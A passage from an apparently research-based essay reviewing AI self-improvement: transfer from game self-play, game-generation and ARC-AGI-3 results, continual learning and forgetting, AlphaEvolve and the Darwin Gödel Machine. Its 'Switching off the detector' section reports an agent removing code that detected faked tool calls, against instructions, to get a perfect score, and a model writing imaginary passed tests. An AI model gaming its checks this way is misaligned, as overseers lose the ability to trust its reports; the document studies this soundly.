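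Other results suggest that competition also contributes to the gains. When the researchers replaced self-play with a fixed opponent, the model learned at first and then levelled off. By step 384 it was winning 62.5% of its games against the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but its reasoning scores had improved less than with self-play. Any opponent that plays properly should teach a model to make legal moves, so learning to do that can't explain all of the gain from self-play. Training against a random opponent failed altogether, which Liu, Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the gains aren't an artefact of the kind seen with random rewards. This is a weaker control than rewarding the model at random, because a random opponent also changes the positions on which the model practises.

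They also looked for habits that the model might have carried from games into mathematics. In poker it would write "Case 1: fold" and "Case 2: call", and in algebra it would try $n=0$, $n=1$ and so on. Late in training, according to GPT-4.1's labels, the model worked through cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The similar rates of working through cases hint at transfer, but the method is so common that the model may well have learned it in pre-training.

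### Games that launch and games that work

Writing a complete video game is closer to ordinary work, because a program can check only some of what matters. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a short description of a game into a full project in Godot, a free game engine. Its 140 tasks fall into 15 families, such as platformers and strategy games. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these families for training and kept four (horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games) for testing.

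The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects. The model then wrote eight projects for each training description, and the verifier briefly ran each one in Godot and rejected it if the engine reported any error. Of the 888 projects, 73 passed. After removing duplicates and keeping at most two per description, the researchers added the remaining 67 to the reference projects and trained a new copy of the model from the original weights. They did this three times.

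On the four unseen families, the share of projects that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. Three repetitions of the whole training sequence gave similar results. Adding 67 duplicates of reference projects instead of new ones lowered the share from 8.8% to 5.6%. Replacing the strict check with a lenient one, which had accepted 887 of the 888 projects, left the share at 8.6%. The gain in the first round therefore depended on the strict check's verdicts, not merely on training on more text.

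The skill that carried over seems fairly basic. All 815 rejected projects contained code or settings that Godot couldn't parse, and shooters need valid code as much as platformers do. The game families were new to the model, but the language, engine and check were the same, so this is transfer across genres, which is much narrower than transfer to another kind of work.

The loop also made the model more reliable without clearly enabling it to solve new tasks. On four of the 25 test tasks, the starting model had failed in all 32 attempts, while the trained model succeeded at least once on each. But when Zhou and colleagues gave the starting model another 512 attempts per task, it solved all four. On the hardest, it succeeded 3 times in 512 attempts, compared with 6 times in 32 for the trained model. The starting model would need between 25 and 35 attempts to match a single attempt by the trained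 one. This result shows that sharpening can carry over to descriptions that the model never trained on.

A game that launches may still be worthless. To show this, the researchers wrote one project in which one object drifts about and another follows the pointer, then submitted it for all 25 descriptions. It launched every time, but a language model that compared the code with the description rejected it every time, while accepting 19 of the 25 reference projects. By this model's judgments, projects that both launched and did what the description asked nearly tripled, from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, even though nothing in training rewarded this directly. But launches rose almost fivefold, so the share of launching games that matched their description fell from roughly 57% to 34%.

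It is harder still to judge whether any of them is a good game. *GameCraft-Bench* replays recorded inputs, films the result and has a model judge score it against a hidden list of criteria. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the scores of 16 systems, all of which did better on game mechanics than on depth of content. They produced recognisable rules more consistently than games with much to do in them. The judge's scores are also easy to inflate. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing coloured rectangles with real artwork raised a game's art score to 1.8 times its previous value, with the code unchanged, and that randomly chosen artwork worked just as well. They therefore kept this judge out of the training loop.

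A second experiment, on short programming problems, measured how much a less exact verifier reduces the gains. It held the number of accepted solutions fixed and varied the share that were correct. The model gained 7.39 points on new problems when all were correct and 3.59 when half were. When solutions were only filtered, wrongly rejecting good ones had almost no effect as long as enough remained. Discarding three-quarters of them made no measurable difference, while letting in a quarter of bad ones reduced the gain by 1.58 points. Under GRPO, however, a wrong rejection pushes the model away from a correct answer, and wrongly rejected solutions damaged the training signal at least as much as wrongly accepted ones.

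### ARC-AGI-3

In all these studies, the researchers told the model what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People solved all 135 games the first time they saw them, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

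The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the level is worth

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. At launch, the person's action count, $h$, came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a low score could mean that the AI took many more actions to find a solution or that it found none.

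The scores rose very quickly. They depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Model | Official harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at the launch | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

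ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two results for Astra, which date from September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. If it works out on its twelfth move that a red switch moves a wall, but writes down only where it is standing, it has to rediscover what the switch does on the thirteenth. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, condensing the record when it gets too long, so Astra can build on its earlier thinking. The model's weights are the same in both harnesses.

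Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the other harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found the same with its previous model in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such settings if they are general features available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The distinction matters because one hand-made harness took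 Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, but to 0% on one they didn't.

Both of Astra's scores are genuine. The lower one allows a fairer comparison with other companies' models, and the higher one is a better guide to what a customer can get out of Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

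Astra also learned the games efficiently. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. It developed its own shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to a machine. These results are good evidence that Astra can form a working model of a game it hasn't seen, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that such models only repeat familiar solutions.

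### Why the score can't be credited to a loop

It is much weaker evidence about what produced that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in all three, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to any one of them. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require a version of Astra trained without it, which outsiders don't have.

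The games may also have become more familiar. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a developer could write thousands of similar ones and use them for RLVR. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and calls targeted training plausible, though Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning.

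Results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some reason to doubt that gains on ARC-AGI-3 transfer to unfamiliar games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, but acknowledges that his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice at that kind of puzzle, which Astra may also have had. ARC-AGI-3 can score every game exactly, so even a perfect result doesn't show how well a model would do at work that nobody can score.

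### Do less checkable skills keep up?

The leading companies train on many kinds of task at once and publish little about the mixture, so their results can be interpreted in different ways. In June 2026, Anthropic presented checkable and less checkable skills as improving together. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the less checkable skills improve less and may level off lower. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that being able to practise a task easily and repeatedly matters as much as being able to check the result.

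Even if the two kinds of skill improved at the same rate, this would be weak evidence of transfer. A company can train a model on mathematics with an answer key and on writing with human preferences, and a better pre-trained model would help with both. Measuring how much mathematics training improves writing requires training on mathematics alone. Huan and colleagues did this on a small scale. The average mathematics score rose by 26 points, while instruction following rose by less than one point.

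That result is closer to what Ord expects. So is the fall, among the games that launched, in the share that matched their description. But a model that already follows most instructions has less room to improve than one that fails most mathematics problems, so the difference in points exaggerates the contrast. Neither experiment runs long enough to show where the less checkable skills would level off.

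Patel's argument is difficult to test because tasks that are easy to check are usually also easy to repeat. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a million times, for example, and each answer is easy to check. Other tasks have only one of these properties. A drug trial can have a fairly clear result but takes years, while a model can write a thousand jokes in minutes but people disagree about which are funny. If practice matters as much as Patel thinks, a model would still learn slowly from drug trials even with a perfect verifier. Neither SPIRAL nor ARC-AGI-3 can separate the two explanations, because their games are both easy to repeat and exactly scored.

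## Whether learning accumulates over a sequence of tasks

When a model learns one task after another, each new task can damage what it learned from earlier ones, and most transfer experiments leave this problem out. Yang and colleagues include continuity in their definition of self-improvement, meaning that each round must build on the results of earlier rounds. Lifelong learning also requires the model to keep old skills and use them to learn later tasks faster. A higher final score does not show that the model has done either, because it could get that score by learning the latest task very well and forgetting the first.

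### Backward and forward transfer

In the earlier example, a model learns string programs, then spreadsheet formulas, then database queries. The table gives made-up scores, in per cent, from testing it on all three after each stage.

| Tested after | String programs | Spreadsheet formulas | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| String programs | 70 | 25 | 15 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 60 | 75 | 30 |
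| Database queries | 55 | 70 | 80 |

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, $b_j$ the score on task $j$ before any training, and $T$ the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i}-b_i\right)$$

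Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in scores on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence. String programs fell from 70 to 55 and spreadsheet formulas from 75 to 70, so backward transfer is (−15 − 5)/2 = −10 points. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer (FWT) is the average gain on a task from the training before it. Spreadsheet formulas had risen from 10 to 25 before their own stage and database queries from 10 to 30, so forward transfer is (15 + 20)/2 = 17.5 points. The average final score of 68.3% does not show either effect.

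A head start is not the same as faster learning. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, therefore compares whole learning curves:

$$FT_i = \frac{A_i - A_i^{b}}{1 - A_i^{b}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the average success rate while the model trains on task $i$, and $A_i^b$ is the same average for a fresh model that trains only on that task. If the fresh model averages 50% and the experienced one 65%, forward transfer is 0.3. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses the same name for the difference in score after training on the task. So "positive forward transfer" can mean a better start, faster learning or a better final result, and one doesn't necessarily imply the others.

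Ordinary training can do very badly when tasks come one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Its final average accuracy was 53% with one pass through each task's examples and 43% with five, because the extra practice on each task made it forget more of the earlier ones. When the examples from all the tasks came in random order, the same network reached 83% with one pass and 89% with five.

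### StudyBench

Keeping old knowledge is of little use if the model can't apply it to new problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, test this with 11 physics textbooks, which contain 1,420 exercises with answers and 646 without. A model studies this material by whatever method the researchers are testing. StudyBench has no separate score for the studying itself, but measures the result with two sets of problems:

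- The Application Set has 88 hard exercises from the same textbooks. The researchers removed these exercises and their solutions from the study material.
- The Transfer Set has 90 problems from physics and astronomy olympiads, which are harder than those in the books.

A problem counts as solved only if a single attempt gets every part right.

The researchers also measure the Guidance Gap, which is how much better a model does on the Transfer Set with hints than without them. A stronger model writes the hints. It reads the official solution, finds textbook passages on the ideas the solution uses, and explains which ideas to use and in what order, without giving the answer. An olympiad problem entered the Transfer Set only if Qwen3-8B failed it eight times without hints and solved it at least once in eight attempts with them. Qwen3-8B therefore scores 0% without hints and 100% with them, if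 one success in eight attempts counts as solving a problem.

The table shows how Qwen3-8B did after studying by seven methods. The figures are percentages solved within eight attempts.

| Method | How it learns | Application | Transfer | Transfer, separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.1 | 0.0 | 56.4 |
| Bonito | Fine-tuning on exercises generated from the books | 21.2 | 4.4 | 35.0 |
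| GRPO | Reinforcement learning with an answer key | 28.4 | 4.1 | 57.0 |
| TTRL | Reinforcement learning on majority votes | 28.8 | 2.6 | 58.6 |
| Intuitor | Reinforcement learning on the model's own confidence | 26.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| R-Zero | Self-play without the books | 29.6 | 4.1 | 58.1 |
| ACE | A "playbook" of notes added to the prompt | 31.1 | 3.0 | 57.3 |
| GEPA | Repeated rewriting of the prompt | 34.9 | 7.0 | 58.6 |

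GEPA did best, but it recovered only 7% of the gain available with the hints, or 5% when each part counts separately. Four of the trained models still solved about 90% of the Transfer problems when given the hints. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that the material is sufficient but the methods fail to turn it into ability.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The hints come from a model that has seen the solution, so they give the right ideas in the right order, which the books don't do. Choosing and ordering those ideas is a large part of solving an olympiad problem. The 0% baseline is also artificial, because a model that fails a problem eight times may still solve it on a later attempt. Bonito's training lowered the model's score on separate parts by 21 points, yet the model still solved 4.4% of whole problems. GEPA's 7% is about six problems out of 90, so some of that gain may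 be luck.

A different weakness of the Application Set is that R-Zero, which never used the textbooks, improved about as much on it as the methods that trained on the textbooks' exercises. Much of the improvement may therefore come from sharpening rather than from knowledge in the books.

Results for other models were mixed. Llama 3.2 3B hardly improved on the Application Set, although GRPO raised its score on separate Transfer parts from 14.9% to 22.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40.0% of the Transfer problems in one attempt without any study. GEPA raised this to 41.1% and ACE lowered it to 33.3%, but each figure comes from a single run.

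Five of the loops were also followed over time, with total budgets from 8 to 614 GPU-hours, and all five flattened or declined. ACE went from 29% to about 40% within 8.5 GPU-hours, then stayed between 38% and 41% for another 54. GEPA reached 44.3% after 30.5 hours and had the same score after 112.5. R-Zero peaked near 42% after 495 hours and ended at 39.1%, Intuitor fell from about 42% to 38.2%, and Bonito never improved. These scores are for separate parts of the Application problems, so they don't show whether transfer also stopped improving. Only ACE had repeated runs, and the declines are small enough to be noise. The flattening is more convincing, and it suggests that running the same loop for longer won't help much.

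### A model that writes its own study notes

StudyBench gives a model one body of material and then tests it. SEAL, a method from MIT described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), updates a model's weights for each new text, which makes it easier to see the effect of successive updates. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers keep the self-edit that leads to the best score and train the original model to write similar ones.

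In the inner loop, the model learns the passage, and in the outer loop, it learns to write useful training data. The outer loop takes a lot of compute because judging each self-edit means training and testing a copy of the model. One round with 50 passages took 750 small training runs.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model answered 32.7% correctly without training on the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on its own notes as well. After two rounds of the outer loop, its notes brought the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes by the much stronger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages together, the outer loop helped less, raising the score from 41.0% to 43.8%.

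SEAL also learned to choose training settings for visual puzzles from the first ARC benchmark. The share of choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with the best settings.

To test retention, Zweiger and colleagues then had the model learn eight passages one after another and keep every update. Scores on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. This is unsurprising because the reward depends only on the score right after one update, so a self-edit isn't penalised for damaging older knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can reject or scale down an update before it does too much damage.

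SEAL learns how to learn in a limited sense, since practice on some passages helps it absorb others. But it practised on each passage separately and wasn't trained to keep what it had learned. It also needs questions and reference answers for every passage, so it is not a closed loop.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal scores on the new task, GRPO had left the old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning had often damaged them.

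The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

This explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images and 71% in the language models.

Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra in 45% of attempts and with a diagram in 15%, and gets it wrong in the other 40%. If a verifier discards the wrong answers, 75% of the remaining solutions use algebra and 25% use a diagram. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to make every answer correct, this one changes the model least, as measured by KL divergence. Fine-tuning on solutions that all use an unfamiliar third method could change the model much more.

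On the science questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO, so learning from wrong answers was not the main reason GRPO caused little forgetting. This supports the idea that a loop such as STaR can avoid much of the damage that Huan and colleagues saw when models imitated another model's solutions.

Learning from a model's own attempts doesn't always prevent forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports serious forgetting when reinforcement learning runs through a sequence of reasoning tasks with images and text. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model didn't prevent it, and made new tasks harder to learn. In robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding forgetting also required a large pre-trained model and a method that updates relatively few parameters. Forgetting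 can also happen without a change of task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes RLVR runs in which models stop being able to solve problems they had solved earlier in training.

### Less forgetting is not accumulation

A model can keep its old skills without learning anything new, so a lack of forgetting doesn't show that learning accumulates. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning protects old skills by keeping the model close to its original behaviour, but the sharpening account would also predict that closeness. Their experiments add one new task at a time, so they can't show whether skills build on one another.

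In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning accumulates over five sequences of text or image puzzles. They compared a model trained on the tasks in order with one trained on all of them together for the same total number of steps. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average, but the sequential model's final score was 88% of the jointly trained model's.

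They explain the difference by splitting the final average into four parts:

$$\text{Final} = \text{Base} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{FWT} + \text{TLG} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

The task-learning gain (TLG) is the average improvement on a task during its own stage. In the three-task example, TLG is 50 points, and the sum is 13.3 + 11.7 + 50 − 6.7 = 68.3. A model that forgets nothing can therefore still end up with a poor average if it learns each new task badly or gets no head start from earlier ones.

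The best remedy was to mix problems from earlier tasks into later training and have the current model answer them afresh. This brought the final score to 103% of joint training and raised the average by 6.4 points over plain sequential training. Better learning of the current task added 4.9 points and larger head starts added 2.4, while slightly worse forgetting subtracted 0.9. On a sequence of ten algorithmic puzzles, the final score was 63.3% with fresh answers and 49.9% without any old problems. Reusing answers from an earlier version of the model lowered it to 47.5%.

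This is the best evidence here that skills can support one another over a sequence. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, the model improved before it had trained on the puzzle and again while it trained on later tasks. But the tasks within each sequence were closely related, exact verifiers scored all of them, and the whole sequence lasted only 500 training steps. Luo and colleagues also measured the model's head start on tasks rather than how fast it learned them, so it's still unclear whether the tenth task took less practice than a fresh model would have needed.

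### Learning stored in notes and prompts

A model can also store what it learns outside its weights, leaving them unchanged. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that had worked in a skill library and reused them in later tasks. ACE keeps written strategies and warnings, while GEPA reviews the model's attempts and rewrites its instructions. These changes take effect at once, and people can read and undo them. However, the model has to find the right note and know when to apply it. Space is also limited. In StudyBench, ACE had to drop the least useful notes once its notes exceeded 12,000 tokens in total.

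Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that an agent can forget even when its weights are fixed. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four sequences of changing tasks, with 50 training tasks in each block, and compared three methods. ReasoningBank retrieves the most similar note from past tasks, GEPA rewrites part of the prompt, and Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the notes and the program that runs the agent. By the end, average scores had risen by 2.5 points with ReasoningBank, 3.7 with GEPA and 1.4 with Meta-Harness.

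One sequence shows how notes can interfere with each other. In the first block, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, users supplied all the details and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised the score on the first kind of task by 15.5 points, then lost 13 of those points during the second block. ReasoningBank lost 8 of its 12.5 points, because the two kinds of request look so similar that it could retrieve the wrong note. Meta-Harness kept its gain on the first task but ended 2 points below its starting score on the second.

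The results also showed little sign that learning became faster or better later in a sequence. One set of database questions came first in one sequence and last in another, after two unrelated tasks. GEPA gained 7.5 points on it when it came first and 6.0 when it came last. With only 50 test questions, that difference means little, but it isn't evidence that experience helped.

Keeping each task's memory separate prevents interference, but also stops learning from accumulating across tasks. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a method that learns mathematics, science and code in turn and gives each stage its own memory module. The method was the only one in the comparison that finished above the untrained model, with an average gain of 10.4%. It had zero forgetting, but also zero forward and backward transfer, meaning that learning one subject did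 not help with another.

### Few tests of closed loops

Researchers have begun to build better tests for agents that learn over time. *PATH-Bench* (2026) compares task histories that should improve performance against ones that should reduce it. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents reuse procedures in areas such as web research and software engineering. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) distinguishes corrections within a task from changes that last beyond it.

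Very few studies, however, follow a loop that relies on its own verdicts while the tasks change. SEAL uses reference answers, Luo and colleagues use exact verifiers, and the agents in Chen, Huang and colleagues' study learn from outside reports of success or failure. The 15-round runs of R-Zero and similar methods are long enough to show a decline, but they mostly stay within mathematics. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) is a rare exception. Its model learns from a stream of problems using internal feedback and stores the results in small memory modules. The claim that a closed loop can accumulate skills over a long and varied sequence of tasks is still largely untested.

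## Programs and agents that rewrite themselves

An agent with fixed weights can rewrite the program around its model, including its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. The new program may be a better product, meaning that it scores higher at its task. It may also be a better improver, meaning that it improves the next program more than its predecessor would have with the same time and money. A loop can make better products for years, but it will speed up only if it also makes better improvers.

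### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for programs in a loop. A language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

Suppose the task is to fit 25 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple starting program places equal circles in a 5 × 5 grid, which gives a total of 2.5. The language model might add a routine that lets some circles grow while others shrink. The evaluator runs the new program, rejects it if any circles overlap, and otherwise returns the total. The best correct programs go into a database that supplies the examples for the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve also keeps the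 database varied, for instance by evolving several populations separately. This variety prevents one early success from crowding out all the other programs.

The method needs a score that rewards partial progress. A total of 2.51 is slightly better than the grid's, so the next change can start from there. Lean gives no partial credit for a failed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AlphaEvolve would have nothing to build on.

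Where a suitable score exists, the results go beyond benchmarks. AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions. Researchers have also used it to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google's own models may matter less than one might think. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, although the two systems had different budgets.

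### Savings in training

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and low-level code for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's engineering uses. Training a language model is largely matrix multiplication, so faster code for it can make the next model cheaper to train. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its models had improved the efficiency of its own training, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

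A rough calculation shows how weak this kind of feedback can be. Suppose the new code saves 1% of the computation in a training run, and the developer uses the saving to train the next model for slightly longer. Suppose also, generously, that a model with 1% more training finds improvements that are 1% larger. The next saving is then 1.01% instead of 1%, so the feedback has saved an extra 0.01% of the training computation. By comparison, a company whose training computation grows fourfold each year adds 1% through ordinary spending in less than three days.

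A much larger saving would matter more, but there is a limit to how fast code for a fixed operation can run. Cheaper training also doesn't show that the next model writes better programs, so the savings are a poor test of whether the improver itself gets better. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore good evidence that it produces better programs. Evidence of a better improver has to come from systems that modify the part of themselves that makes the changes.

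### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding benchmarks.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive. The system picks the next agent to modify from this archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring, but even weak agents have some chance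 of being picked.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds each on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has mostly shorter exercises in several programming languages. The agent acquired a tool for viewing chosen lines of a file, a more precise way to replace text, and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model pick the best. These are sensible changes that a human engineer might also have made.

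The controls change one part of the method at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version of the method | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modifies the best-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

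When the starting agent made every change, the method still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore needed only a fixed improver with an archive, not self-improvement. The other two-fifths are evidence that the agents also became better at modifying agents. The share of new versions that could still edit code supports this too, since it was 51.3% with the full method and 32.5% with the fixed improver. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ten-point difference between the two methods on Polyglot is therefore unlikely to be luck, though reruns with the fixed improver would make this more certain.

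The archive mattered even more. Without it, one bad change handicaps every later version, and the agent made little progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a method that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The 24-point gain on Polyglot overstates the improvement, because the 50 tasks used to measure it also helped determine which agents the system modified and which it counted as best. On the full benchmark, performance rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks weren't noticeably easier. The gap between the two gains looks like the selection effect that Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated for loops that keep whatever scores best.

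### Transfer to other models and languages

If the changes are useful in general, they should also help when a different language model runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran the starting and evolved agents with other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the starting agent solved 23.0% of tasks and the evolved one 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 19.0% and 59.5%. The newer Claude did slightly worse than the older one in the starting agent but much better in the evolved one, which suggests that the simple starting tools had limited it.

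On Polyglot, the changes barely helped other models. Zhang and colleagues evolved the Polyglot agent with o3-mini attempting the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the evolved agent scored 33.3% and the starting agent 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they scored 36.8% and 35.6%. Gains of little more than one point are weak evidence of generality, although Zhang and colleagues count them as support for it. The changes may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

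Transfer between benchmarks was uneven as well. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only slightly above the starting agent's 20.0%. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent that evolved mainly on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them. This breadth is useful, but every test was a coding benchmark with a program to check the result.

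### Switching off the detector

Zhang and colleagues also asked the system to fix a specific fault. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record to read, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its imaginary result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding these imitations and using its tools properly.

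One version scored 1.67 without cheating, after its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it.

The agents couldn't see the code that checked for the markers. When Zhang and colleagues left it visible, such cheating became more common. A generator that trains against a flawed verifier also learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes, but here the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence. A self-modifying agent therefore needs a verifier that is entirely outside the code it can change.

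### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that writing code is both its task and its means of modifying itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own program. Even in coding, an agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors, therefore guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is.

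*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the improvement procedure itself gets better. In the original system, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns the test records into an instruction for the next change. A hyperagent instead combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The underlying language model doesn't change.

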